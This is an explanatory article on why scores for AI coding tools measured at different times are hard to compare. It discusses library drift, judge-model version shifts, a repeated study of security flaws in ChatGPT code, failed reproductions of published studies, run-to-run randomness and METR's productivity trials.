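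The benchmark asks models to write new code for a stated version and includes only problems where the version matters, so these figures don't measure how fast existing code ages. To measure that, researchers would have to run stored programs again under later versions. Many programs use few libraries or only stable functions, and would probably keep working.

Library changes can bias a comparison between an old model and a new one. A model learns from code written for the libraries of its time, and many prompts don't specify a library version. Suppose two models each solve 60 of 100 tasks with the libraries that were current when they appeared, but five of the older model's correct programs call functions that have since been removed. With today's libraries, the older model scores 55 and the newer one 60. Testing with old libraries could instead favour the older model, because the newer one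 might call functions that didn't exist yet.

### Adding and correcting tests

If a program must pass every test, adding tests can lower its score but never raise it. Correcting a faulty test can raise a score if the old test rejected correct solutions, as some tests in SWE-bench Verified did.

More thorough tests don't affect all models equally. GitChameleon has a short visible test for each problem, which models can use to debug their code, and a more comprehensive hidden set that determines the official score. Misra and colleagues report scores on both sets for code that models wrote without seeing any test results.

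| Model | Visible tests | Hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.0% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 54.0% | 49.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.1% | 48.5% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro leads GPT-4.1 by 11.9 points on the visible tests but by only 1.5 on the hidden ones, which is well within the margin of error. Subtracting a fixed number of points therefore wouldn't make an old score from short tests comparable with a new score from longer ones.

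### Replacing the judge model

When an LLM grades the code, a new version of that LLM can change the scores too. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested this by giving identical texts to older and newer versions of the same judges. They describe the score that version *v* of a judge gives to a text *x* as

$$s_v(x) = g_v\left(w_v^\top z(x) + b_v\right)$$

Here *z*(*x*) is the judge's assessment of the text on several criteria, and *w* is the weight of each criterion. The offset *b* makes the judge stricter or more lenient overall, and the function *g* turns the result into a score. If only *b* changes, evaluators can convert old scores into new ones. If *w* changes, some pairs of texts swap ranks, and no conversion based on the old scores alone can restore the order. If *g* becomes nearly flat, the judge gives almost everything the same score.

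For their test on code, Zhang and Yang used 24 correct Python solutions and 24 with a planted bug. Three pairs of judges scored each solution three times.

| Judge | Shift in average score | Gap between correct and faulty code, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | None detected | 4.9 → 4.6 |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | None detected | 1.61 → 4.64 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | Up from 5.04 to 6.83 | 1.66 → 1.50 |

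A coding tool would have appeared to improve by almost two points with the newer Mistral judge, without any change in its code. The two Gemma versions gave similar average scores, so an evaluator who checked only the average would have missed that the newer one was much better at telling correct code from faulty code. The study used a small sample and only one set of grading instructions.

The effect also depends on what the judge is grading. In Zhang and Yang's main experiment, which used proposals for machine-learning research, the newer Mistral version gave 93% of the proposals the same score, even though it still wrote specific comments on each one. Qwen became more lenient on proposals while its scores for code hardly moved, so checking a judge on one kind of text doesn't show that it is stable on another.

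Newer judge models aren't consistently stricter or more lenient. GPT-5.5 scored 220 proposals 0.73 standard deviations lower than GPT-5.4 did. With a pass mark of 6, the two versions gave different pass/fail results for about a third of the proposals. DeepSeek's larger V4 model was more lenient than its smaller one on 48 proposals.

Some of the disagreement between versions is due to chance. When GPT-5.5 graded the 220 proposals twice, 18.2% of the proposals in the top 30% differed between the two runs. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, 27.3% differed, so the new version accounts for only about nine percentage points.

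*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared successive releases of the MiniMax model as judges on general tasks, most of which involved choosing the better of two answers. None of the nine comparisons between neighbouring releases showed a significant difference in accuracy. Judges with similar accuracy can still reach different verdicts. Two judges that are each right 80% of the time can disagree on up to 40% of choices between two answers if they make their mistakes on different ones.

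The judge's instructions matter as well as its version. *Who Drifted* (2026) simulates an unannounced change in grading policy by keeping the model fixed and telling it to choose the lower score whenever it hesitates between two. An evaluator who records only the judge's name and version would have no record of such a change.

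## Security flaws in ChatGPT code, tested in 2024 and again in 2025

Belozerov and colleagues changed the model, the sample of code and the list of confirmed flaws between their two rounds, so the rise in detection from 56% to about 80% has several possible causes. Because the paper reports results for each flaw, readers can make a fairer comparison and check which explanations fit the dates.

### Real conversations from 2023 and 2024

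The code comes from DevGPT, a collection of conversations between software developers and ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 at the time. In late May 2023, OpenAI introduced public links for sharing conversations. Between July and October, Xiao, Treude and colleagues (2023) took nine snapshots of the conversations people had shared through these links on GitHub and Hacker News, a technology discussion site. The last snapshot, from 12 October 2023, contains 19,106 pieces of code.

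For their first round, Belozerov and colleagues ran four static scanners on the 1,586 C, C++ and C# files from that snapshot, and the scanners flagged 124. They set aside near-repeats from the same conversation, read the remaining 64 files and confirmed 32 flaws in 26 of them. Nearly half of the weakness labels they assigned were for unchecked input or buffer overflow, where a program writes more data into a block of memory than the block can hold. In October 2024, they sent the 26 files to GPT-4o and asked it to find and fix any security problems.

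In September 2025, they tested three newer models on an enlarged set of 56 flaws in 48 files. Half of the flaws came from a DevGPT snapshot dated 14 May 2024.

| | GPT-4o, 2024 | GPT-4.1, 2025 | GPT-5, 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 18 of 32 (56%) | 46 of 56 (82%) | 44 of 56 (79%) | 45 of 56 (80%) |
| Flaws fixed | 17 of 32 (53%) | 42 of 56 (75%) | 44 of 56 (79%) | 43 of 56 (77%) |

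The researchers acknowledge a gap of at least four months between the conversations and their tests. Based on the snapshot dates, the gap was at least a year in the first round and 16 months in the second.

The repair figures are less reliable than the detection figures. The flaw-by-flaw results for GPT-4o show 16 fixes, not 17. When the paper divides the 2025 results by who wrote the code, the fixes add up to 45 for GPT-4.1 and 44 for Claude, instead of 42 and 43. The abstract also mentions rescanning the repaired code, but the section on further work lists this as a plan.

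### What changed between the rounds

| | October 2024 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 |
| Version recorded | "Latest" GPT-4o | Dated versions |
| Files scanned | 1,586 | 2,315 |
| Confirmed flaws from the 2023 snapshot | 32 | 28 |
| Confirmed flaws from the 2024 snapshot | None | 28 |

The temperature setting differed too.

The researchers even changed the answer key for the old code, dropping four of the original 32 flaws. One was a call to strlen(), a C function that measures the length of a text and can misbehave if the text has no end marker. In this program the text was the fixed word "eth0", which always has one. The first version of the paper counted a missed flaw because GPT-4o did not flag this call, but it also praised the model for assessing the code more accurately than the scanner.

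Excluding the four dropped flaws barely changes GPT-4o's score, which goes from 18 of 32 (56%) to 16 of 28 (57%). The original score has a 95% interval of about 39% to 72%. The 28 flaws that remain allow a comparison on the same code, and the other 28 are a second set for the newer models.

| Model | Found among the 28 older flaws | 95% interval | Found among the 28 newer flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
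| GPT-4o | 16 (57%) | 39–73% | Not tested |
| GPT-4.1 | 23 (82%) | 64–92% | 23 (82%) |
| GPT-5 | 21 (75%) | 57–87% | 23 (82%) |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22 (79%) | 60–90% | 23 (82%) |

All three newer models also did better on the older flaws alone, so the change of sample doesn't explain the rise. But chance could explain a good part of it. If the two rounds are treated as independent samples, GPT-4.1's gain of 25 points has a rough 95% interval of 2 to 48 points. The interval runs from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 42 for GPT-5, and from a loss of 2 to a gain of 45 for Claude.

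The newer models also missed some flaws that GPT-4o had found. GPT-4.1 and Claude missed an unsafe use of scanf(), a function that reads typed input. GPT-5 missed two unsafe buffers.

Those two buffers may be one piece of evidence. They are in different files, but both are on line 14 and have nearly the same description, and each file has a second flaw involving the same function call. All three newer models had the same results on both files. In the newer set, two flaws of the same type are both on line 78 of C++ files, and no model found either. Duplication is plausible because *Do Prompt Patterns Affect Code Quality?* (2025) found duplicate conversations in DevGPT, and Xiao and colleagues report that 940 of its links appear in more than one place. If some flaws are near-copies, the true intervals are wider than those in the table.

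The researchers did not formally repeat the test, although they saw little variation in informal trials. They also didn't count false alarms. Every model reported extra problems in every file, and the researchers checked only whether the models' lists included the known flaws. One file consisted of a single harmless line that wrote a message to an error log, but GPT-4o reported at least three problems in it. A model that lists 20 possible problems per file will find more of the known flaws than an equally skilled model that lists five, so the higher scores could partly come from longer lists of warnings.

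### Which models could have seen the answers

Whether the newer models could have trained on the preprint, the first-round results or DevGPT depends on when each became public.

The preprint appeared in April 2025, on the 9th or later, since its reference list includes a website that the researchers visited that day. The first round's results are in a public GitHub repository, in a folder dated 22 October 2024. They went online between that date and the release of the preprint, which describes the repository as public.

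OpenAI's *GPT-5* page gives 30 September 2024 as that model's training cutoff, and Anthropic's *Models overview* gives March 2025 for Claude Opus 4.1. The table shows the stage at which each model could have been trained on the material. "Later training" means post-training on data from after the cutoff.

| | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training cutoff | 1 June 2024 | 30 September 2024 | March 2025 |
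| Date of version or release | 14 April 2025 | 7 August 2025 | 5 August 2025 |
| Conversations, public in 2023 | Main training | Main training | Main training |
| First-round results, public between October 2024 and April 2025 | Later training only | Later training only | Main training, if public by March 2025 |
| Preprint, April 2025 | Practically impossible | Later training only | Later training only |

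GPT-4.1 is the most informative case because the preprint had been online for at most five days when OpenAI finalized that version of the model, too little time to realistically train on it and test the result. Yet GPT-4.1 found more flaws than either of the other models. The preprint therefore can't be the main reason for the improvement, unless GPT-4.1 improved for a different reason than the other two models.

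Training on the preprint would also have helped a model little. The preprint identifies each flaw by file and line number and prints only a few of the programs, whereas the models were given code to inspect. The repository would have helped more, since it contains the original programs and GPT-4o's answers. Claude is the only one of the three models whose main training data could have included these results, and it did no better than GPT-4.1.

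The preprint and the first-round results cover only the 2023 snapshot, so a model that had learned the answers from them should have done better on the older flaws than on the newer ones, but none did. GPT-4.1 found 23 of 28 in each set, and GPT-5 and Claude did slightly worse on the older set.

With 28 flaws in each set, this check could miss a true advantage of up to about 20 points on the older flaws. The two sets may also differ in difficulty. Two of the newer flaws are categorized as "dead code" and "irrelevant code", which a model asked about security might reasonably ignore. Without them, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 each found 23 of 26 newer flaws (88%) and Claude found 22 (85%), which is further from the pattern leaked answers would produce.

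### Exposure to the conversations themselves

The dates don't rule out training on DevGPT. The first public archive, *DevGPT* (2023), went online on 13 August 2023, and another version followed on 9 November, both before all three models' cutoffs. Zenodo, a research data site, published the archive with the May 2024 snapshot only on 24 July 2025, but the conversations in it were already public as shared links by May 2024. The models could have seen the code in both sets, so their equal scores on the two sets can't be used to tell whether this kind of exposure occurred. OpenAI also had its own copies, because the conversations took place on its service.

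But GPT-4o could also have been trained on the DevGPT conversations. According to TechTarget, its training data end in October 2023, two months after the first DevGPT archive appeared. Exposure to the conversations can explain the rise only if the newer models were trained on many more of them or memorized them better.

The conversations also probably contained few explanations of the flaws or how to fix them. Developers who shared flawed programs usually didn't know about the flaws, and ChatGPT usually hadn't identified them when it wrote the code. Some conversations may have included corrected code, and later studies of DevGPT may have discussed particular programs. A model trained on those corrections or discussions would have an advantage, but the published results don't show how large it might be.

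The main cause is more likely a real improvement in the models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* reports that GPT-4.1 scored 54.6% on SWE-bench Verified, 21.4 points more than GPT-4o. That gain is similar to the one on the older flaws, but the similarity is weak evidence because SWE-bench Verified has its own contamination problems and tests repairs to Python projects, while Belozerov and colleagues tested flaw detection in C-family code.

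The researchers have become more confident in describing the result. In a later post about the work, *Can AI find and repair insecure code?*, they say the rise suggests LLMs are improving, and they no longer mention leakage. The dates give less reason to worry about the preprint, but the small sample and the uncounted false alarms are still reasons for caution.

The most useful missing number is GPT-4o's score on the 28 newer flaws. If GPT-4o found about 16 of them, the newer models would have the same lead on code that neither the preprint nor the first-round results covered. If it found 22 or 23, they would lead only on the older code, and leaked answers would be a more plausible explanation.

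Such a test is becoming harder to run. Because the version of GPT-4o wasn't recorded, a new test might use a different one. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, but didn't withdraw it from the API. The August 2025 snapshot of GPT-5 is due to shut down on 11 December 2026, according to *GPT-5*, a third-party guide to the model.

### Whether GPT-4o was bad at checking its own code

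In the first round, GPT-4o found 8 of the 10 flaws in code that users had pasted into ChatGPT, but only 10 of the 22 in code that ChatGPT had written. Belozerov and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o performed far worse on its own code, and that the 2025 results show models have clearly improved at inspecting their own work.

The code came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, not GPT-4o, which OpenAI released on 13 May 2024, seven months after the 2023 snapshot. The second snapshot is dated one day after that release, which left almost no time for GPT-4o conversations to enter it. GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 are newer and can't have written any of the code. The study therefore tests, at most, whether models find flaws less often in ChatGPT's code than in code that users supplied, not whether a model can find its own mistakes.

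Even that difference is uncertain. With so few flaws, a gap at least as large as that between 8 of 10 and 10 of 22 would arise by chance about 12% of the time if the origin of the code made no difference. The labels also changed between rounds. The first version of the paper attributes 10 of the 32 flaws to users, while the second attributes 11 of the remaining 28 to users. Removing flaws can't increase that number, so the researchers must have relabelled at least one.

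They also write that all the newer models did slightly better on users' code. But in their detection figures, Claude did better on ChatGPT's code, where it found 26 of 31 flaws (84%), than on users' code, where it found 19 of 25 (76%). For GPT-4.1, the flaws detected in the two kinds of code add up to 48, two more than the reported total.

### How secure the code was

The researchers also assessed how secure ChatGPT's code was in 2023 and early 2024. Contamination of the newer models doesn't affect this assessment, because the scanners and the researchers identified the flaws without those models. The results do depend on the scanners. On the first snapshot, Flawfinder raised 211 warnings (208 of them low-severity notes), Cppcheck 24, Snyk 20 and Semgrep 10. The researchers recorded each scanner's version, so others can at least check whether a newer version flags more of the same code.

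The researchers found 56 flaws in 48 of 2,315 files, or about 2% of files. This percentage is an unreliable estimate of how often ChatGPT wrote insecure code. Some of the flawed files came from users. The researchers read only files that a scanner had flagged, so they would have missed any flaw that all the scanners missed. They also removed near-repeats before counting flaws, but the total of 2,315 still includes them. Both choices make the percentage too low. Developers chose which conversations to share, and many snippets are fragments of larger programs, which makes some flaws hard to judge.

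A more basic problem is that the paper's conclusion about ChatGPT and developers changed between versions. The first version concludes that ChatGPT's code is more likely to contain flaws, because 22 of the 32 flaws came from ChatGPT and 10 from users. With the enlarged set, the split became 31 to 25, and the journal version concludes that the two kinds of code are about equally likely to have flaws.

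Neither conclusion follows unless we know how many of the scanned files came from each source. If ChatGPT wrote three quarters of the files, its 31 flaws were spread over three times as many files as the 25 in users' code, so users' code had more than twice as many flaws per file. If ChatGPT and users each wrote half, ChatGPT's code had slightly more flaws per file.

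## What happened when published studies were run again

In a strict repetition, unlike in the second round of Belozerov and colleagues' study, researchers try to change nothing. They run another team's code on that team's data and check whether they get the published numbers. Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) tried this with papers from two leading software engineering conferences, ICSE 2024 and ASE 2024, in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*.

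The researchers began with 85 papers that had experimented with LLMs. Of these, 69 used OpenAI's models, and 18 of the 69 seemed to come with complete code and data. Only five of the 18 were usable. The researchers reproduced two of the five in part and none in full.

### How they decided whether a result had come back

Because a model can answer differently each time, Angermeir and colleagues ran each study up to 30 times, stopping early if the cost reached $500. For each published value, they estimated the range that would contain the middle 95% of such runs. They used a Bayesian bootstrap, in which they gave the observed runs random weights, calculated the percentiles, repeated this 10,000 times and averaged the results. They counted a published value as likely to be reproducible if it fell inside the range.

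| What the model had to do | Original model | Model in the repetition | Original values inside the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate code | GPT-4, version not stated | gpt-4-0613 | 0 of 2 |
| Summarize code | gpt-3.5-turbo, version not stated | gpt-3.5-turbo-0125 | None |
| Write regular expressions (text-search patterns) | gpt-3.5-turbo, June 2023 | gpt-3.5-turbo-0125 | 5 of 26 |
| Find security flaws in C and C++ | GPT-3.5, version not stated | gpt-3.5-turbo-0125 | About two thirds |
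| Parse logs | gpt-3.5-turbo-0125 | The same | 25 of 32 |

A study can easily fail to reproduce in full even if nothing has changed. If it has 32 values, each with an independent 95% chance of landing in its range, all 32 will land there only 19% of the time. The last column is therefore more informative than the "none in full" result.

The test is also easier to pass when results vary more between runs. In one setup of the security study, precision (the share of warnings that were correct) ranged from 50% to 82% between runs. The original 75.2% therefore counted as reproduced, although someone repeating the study once could have got 53%. In the log-parsing study, an original value of 0.995 counted as a failure because the reruns never went below 0.996.

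The code-summarization result is more serious because the conclusion changed along with the numbers. The original study proposed a way of adding information to prompts. In the rerun, this method still slightly beat the simpler baseline for Java but did worse than it for Python and PHP.

### A gap of 28 points in code translation

*Lost in Translation* (Pan, Sankar and colleagues, 2023) tested how well seven models translate programs between languages. A translation succeeded if it compiled, ran without errors and passed the tests. GPT-4 succeeded in 79.9% of its translations of 200 Python programs into C, C++, Go and Java, and in 85.5% of its translations of 200 Go programs.

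Angermeir and colleagues repeated these two parts 15 times, at about $30 per run. The 95% range was 45.6% to 55.3% for Python and 50.1% to 54.5% for Go, and no run exceeded 56%.

The range for Python extends too far down for chance to explain. The original figures come from one attempt per translation, but across 800 translations, independent luck should move the total by at most about 3.5 points in either direction. Something may therefore have affected many translations at once in at least one run. Contamination is an unlikely cause, because it would normally raise a later score.

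Angermeir and colleagues may have tested a different version of GPT-4 from the one used by Pan and colleagues, who gave a release date of March 2023 but no snapshot. Angermeir and colleagues chose the June 2023 snapshot. Chen, Zaharia and Zou had found that this snapshot often wrapped its code in Markdown, which could have stopped correct translations from compiling if the original scripts expected bare code. This would explain the whole gap only if the scripts mishandled 35% to 40% of the correct translations.

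The software environment could also have been different. The original materials didn't include a ready-made environment for all five languages, so Angermeir and colleagues built one from the versions listed in the paper, such as Python 3.10 and Go 1.20. But compiler options, extra libraries and time limits can also determine whether a program passes. If every translation into one of the four target languages had failed for such a reason, the Python score would have fallen by about 20 points, roughly two thirds of the gap.

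Pan and colleagues published their translations, so researchers could still separate these explanations by testing the old translations in the rebuilt environment. If GPT-4's translations from Python still pass about 80% of the time, the environment isn't the cause, but if only half pass, it probably is. Researchers could also check the environment by rerunning StarCoder, an open model from the same study. Angermeir and colleagues report neither test, so the gap isn't good evidence that GPT-4 became worse at translating code.

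### Why log parsing held up better

*Stronger, Cheaper and Demonstration-Free Log Parsing with LLMs* (2024) presents a tool that sorts the messages a program records while running. It turns a line such as "Running task 26.0 in stage 26.0" into a template with placeholders for the numbers. Angermeir and colleagues ran the tool 30 times on logs from 16 systems and checked two metrics for each system. Seven values fell outside their ranges, most of them by about 0.01 or less on a scale from 0 to 1, and the largest miss was 0.055.

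This study named an exact snapshot and set the temperature to 0. The tool also leaves the model fairly little to decide. It groups similar messages, prompts the model for one template per group, and reuses that template for later messages that match it. Fixed rules then tidy the format. Scoring compares the results with labelled examples, so no compiler is involved.

Any of these features might have helped, but five studies are too few to tell which. The security study did fairly well without naming its version, and the researchers found no characteristic consistently associated with success.

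### Why most of the studies couldn't be run

Most of the 85 papers could not be rerun, for reasons unrelated to how any model behaved. Thirty-five provided no code or data, and another 15 provided materials too incomplete to recover. Eight identified their model only by a term like "ChatGPT" or "LLM". Only 29 reported the temperature setting.

The 18 more promising papers had problems too, often several at once.

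| Problem | Papers affected, out of 18 |
|---|---|
| Missing scripts or other materials | 6 |
| Unstated or conflicting library versions | 6 |
| Errors in the code | 5 |
| Retired models | 5 |
| Incomplete instructions | 4 |

In addition, ten of the 18 didn't specify an exact model version in their materials.

Retired models are the only problem in the table specific to commercial LLMs. Outsiders can't fix this problem as they could a missing script, because only OpenAI can restore a model it has withdrawn. Most of the code-summarization study used OpenAI's code-davinci-002, so Angermeir and colleagues could repeat only the part that used gpt-3.5-turbo. One of the models in the study of regular expressions had also been retired. Researchers can rerun a study on a newer model, but that model may have been trained on the tasks. Comparing a commercial model with an open one gives some protection,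 because researchers can keep a copy of the open model. Half of the 85 papers made no such comparison.

Angermeir and colleagues did not ask the original researchers for help because they wanted an independent test. The figure of five out of 18 therefore measures how usable the published materials are on their own, and it might have been higher with help.

*Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (Siddiq, Islam-Gomes and colleagues, 2025) checked 640 papers from 2020 to 2025 for similar problems, without rerunning the experiments. It found missing or incomplete code in 35.5% of the papers and unclear versions of models, data or software in 32.2%. Only 13.3% had none of the problems it checked for.

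The true situation is probably worse, because some faults appear only when someone runs the code. Angermeir and colleagues judged 18 papers usable at first inspection, but 13 of them turned out not to be.

The review also shows that the share of papers with code problems fell from 44.1% in 2023 to 31.4% in 2025. The drop may not be progress, because the papers added from 2024 onwards come from three top conferences, while the earlier ones include preprints and a wider range of journals.

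Conferences award badges to papers with good research materials, but a badge doesn't guarantee that a study can be repeated. Of the 34 papers from 2025 with a badge, 17 had unclear versions. Angermeir and colleagues found that about half of the materials with a "reusable" badge didn't meet the badge's requirements a year later.

### Telling chance from drift

Chance scatters scores around an average, while drift moves the average itself. Repeat tests show how wide the scatter is.

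Ouyang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation*, sent each of 829 programming problems to the same ChatGPT snapshot five times. At the default temperature of 1, one of the five programs passed every test and another passed none for 39.63% of the HumanEval problems.

The researchers also measured the share of problems with no test on which all five programs gave the same output. Setting the temperature to 0 cut this share from 47.56% to 18.29% on HumanEval, and from 75.76% to 43.64% on a set of harder contest problems. These figures exaggerate the effect on scores, because two programs that are wrong in different ways count as different. On the contest problems, the average share of tests passed was 16% at temperature 1 and 15% at temperature 0.

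Few researchers had allowed for this. Of 76 papers on code generation that Ouyang and colleagues examined, only 21.1% considered the problem.

Chance also affects the scores of agents, which take many steps and can go in a different direction after any of them. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) combined three models with two agent programs and ran each combination ten times on SWE-bench Verified, at two temperatures. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points.

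The researchers ran two of the models on their own machines, where no provider could switch the version. Even so, the score of one model, Qwen3-32B, varied between 19.8% and 25.2% at temperature 0 with one of the agent programs. Even with the same settings, small differences in how the hardware does calculations can change a word in the model's output, and the agent's later steps then build on that change.

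Setting the temperature to 0 to reduce noise can also lower scores. With one of the agent programs, it lowered the average score of another model, DeepSWE-preview, from 31.4% to 20.4%, and the scores varied just as much as before.

Total scores hide much of the variation. With the other agent program, DeepSWE-preview solved 52.9% of tasks at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% all five times. More than a third of the tasks were solved in some attempts but not others. *AgentLens* (2026) reports a similar pattern for GLM-5.1, also running on the evaluators' own machines. The model's overall score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 points on a 100-point scale over five runs, but 16 of the 32 test cases passed in some runs and failed in others.

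Newer commercial models' scores also vary between runs, some more than others. In *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark of changes to web applications, the overall grade had a standard deviation of 0.004 across three runs of Claude Fable 5. For Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 it was about 0.025, far more than the 0.001 difference between those two models' grades.

In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) measured how much an agent's results vary when it repeats the same job. They had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, testing three agents with two models each and running every pairing 52 times. Scores typically varied more between identical runs than the pairings' averages differed from one another. When they compared pairings on three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Telling the agents apart reliably would take about 39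 to 113 runs of each.

The researchers used the models through hosted services and acknowledge that the model version behind a given name could have changed during the tests. The main runs took only two days, which makes drift less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Given these measurements, chance is a good explanation for a difference of two or three points between single runs of an agent, but it can't explain the 28-point gap in code translation.

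### Repeating studies of developers

Studies of how people use AI tools are even harder to repeat, because the people change as well. Tufano, Pepe and colleagues (2026), in *Developers and Generative AI*, repeated their own study of what open-source developers say they use ChatGPT for. In June 2023, about six months after ChatGPT's release, they had searched GitHub for code changes and discussions in which developers mentioned using it. They searched again in January 2025, read 728 possible cases and confirmed 343 of them.

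The kinds of use were largely the same. Of the original 52 categories, 47 reappeared, and the other five had each come from a single example. But the frequencies of use changed. Help with debugging appeared 3.5 times as often, learning about a technology appeared 53% more often, and refactoring (reorganizing code without changing what it does) appeared 70% less often.

Tufano and colleagues suggest that developers had moved some tasks to tools inside their code editors, such as Copilot. The second study found Copilot writing many descriptions of code changes. But the first study didn't cover Copilot, so there is no earlier figure to show whether developers had switched tools.

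Several other changes could have produced the same pattern. ChatGPT's models had improved, and more people without programming experience were using it. The mix of sources may also have changed. Of the 40 debugging cases in the new sample, 36 came from issues, where people report problems. If issues made up a smaller part of the first sample, debugging would have appeared to grow even if nobody's habits had changed.

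Both rounds also include only people who chose to mention ChatGPT. If developers stop mentioning it for a routine task, its use for that task will seem to fall even if it has risen.

### Why METR's second productivity trial was hard to interpret

A randomized trial avoids some of these problems. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) describes one that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. With the tools of February to June 2025, tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

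In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer tools. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones took part. METR published the results the following February (METR, 2026).

| Group | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

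The results suggest that AI went from slowing developers down to speeding them up, but both later intervals include zero. Only ten of the original 16 developers returned, so the first two rows don't compare the same group.

The participants' behaviour had changed along with the tools. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who did, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One participant said they avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made working without AI even less attractive.

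Random assignment can't correct for this, because it applies only to the tasks that developers submit. If they hold back the tasks on which AI helps most, the trial will underestimate the benefit. METR therefore thinks the true speed-up was probably larger, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much larger.

Some problems could have pushed the result the other way. A developer who has become used to AI may work more slowly without it than before, which would make AI look more helpful even if the tools hadn't improved. Timing was also unreliable for developers using agents, since they often worked on something else while the agent ran.

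Some of this selection was already present in the first trial. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes holding back tasks that felt too important or daunting to do without AI. The comparison between the trials therefore depends on how much the selection grew, which METR couldn't measure precisely. The same developer thought citing the result three months later would be a mistake, because newer models needed much less guidance.

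METR has since considered fixed tasks, shorter and better-paid trials, and assigning each developer to work entirely with or without AI. The last option would stop developers from choosing tasks to suit the rules, but might make it even harder to recruit those who rely on AI most. A survey that METR (2026) published in May doesn't ask anyone to give up AI, but it relies on people's own estimates of how much faster they work, which METR had found unreliable in its first trial.

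## How to compare coding tools measured at different times

By the time researchers notice a problem with a comparison, the old model or software may no longer be available. They should therefore take many of the best precautions in the first round of a study, before they know whether there will be a second.

### Guarding against changes in the model

Using a dated snapshot and recording the date of every run takes almost no effort. The *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* give a sample description with a GPT-4 version (0125-Preview), the service that ran it, the temperature and other settings, the date (10 January 2025) and the system fingerprint. However, a snapshot helps only as long as the provider offers it, and Wagner and colleagues point out that commercial providers don't guarantee to keep old versions available indefinitely.

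A fault in the provider's service can still lower a snapshot's scores, as happened with Claude in August 2025. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), a guide from government bodies in nine countries and the European Union, recommends a small trial run before the full evaluation. If the results differ substantially from published scores for the same model, evaluators should find out why before they continue.

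Researchers can also alternate between the models task by task instead of finishing with one before starting the next. If a library changes halfway through, the change then affects both models about equally. A fault at one provider would still affect only that provider's model, so it helps to spread the requests over several days and compare the results by day. This makes the study longer and requires more careful records.

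In an overlap run, researchers test the old and new models on the same tasks in the same week. Suppose an old model solved 50% of a set of tasks in March. In October, a new model solves 60%, and the old model, rerun that week with the same software, solves 54%. The old model's weights haven't changed, so about 4 points of the 10-point gain come from the test setup, the provider's service or chance. The other 6 are the difference between the models under the same conditions.

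An overlap run doesn't show which part of the setup changed. It also doesn't protect against contamination, because the new model may have trained on tasks that appeared after the old model's release. Both models need several runs, which adds to the cost, and the old model must still be available.

In a multi-year study, researchers can do an overlap run each time they replace a model, comparing the new model directly with the old one. But the errors accumulate. If each of five comparisons is accurate to within 3 points, their total is accurate only to within about 7.

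An open-weight model can be a permanent point of comparison, because researchers can keep a copy and rerun it at every date. If its score on the same tasks changes, the cause must be the test setup or chance. According to the guidelines, it is better if the model's training data are also public, since researchers can check them for the test tasks. But large models need expensive hardware, and open models are often weaker than the best commercial ones. A change in the setup may also affect open and commercial models differently. For example, if a library drops an old function, only programs that call it will fail.

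### Keeping test answers out of training data

Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, gives a rule for deciding whether a task *t* is new enough to test a model *m*:

$$\text{eligible}(t,m) \iff \text{first public date}(t) > \text{training cutoff}(m)$$

A task's first public date is when its underlying material appeared, even if a benchmark added the task much later. To compare several models on the same tasks, researchers need tasks whose first public date is after the models' latest training cutoff, or preferably after their latest release date.

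This leaves few tasks for testing the newest models. Claude Fable 5.1 has a cutoff of June 2026 and came out on 1 September, so in early December 2026 there are about five months of tasks from after the cutoff and three from after the release. LiveCodeBench originally collected about 40 problems a month. The table shows how precise a test would be at that rate for models that solve about half the tasks.

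| Period covered | Tasks | 95% margin for one model's score | 95% margin for the gap between two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 120 | ±9 points | ±13 points |
| 5 months | 200 | ±7 points | ±10 points |
| 12 months | 480 | ±4 points | ±6 points |

The last column treats the two scores as independent, so comparing the models task by task may narrow the uncertainty. Running each task several times reduces the effect of the models' randomness, but the result still depends on which tasks appeared in those months.

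Adding older tasks narrows the margin of error, but Jarmak warns that it can bring in tasks from before a model's cutoff. Collecting more new tasks takes a lot of resources. One system Jarmak describes draws on about 10,000 potential tasks, and only a small fraction pass its automatic checks. The set also has to change as new models appear, which makes scores from different years hard to compare. Jarmak therefore recommends using results on the newest tasks to measure current ability, and reporting results on a fixed older set beside them if readers need to see a trend.

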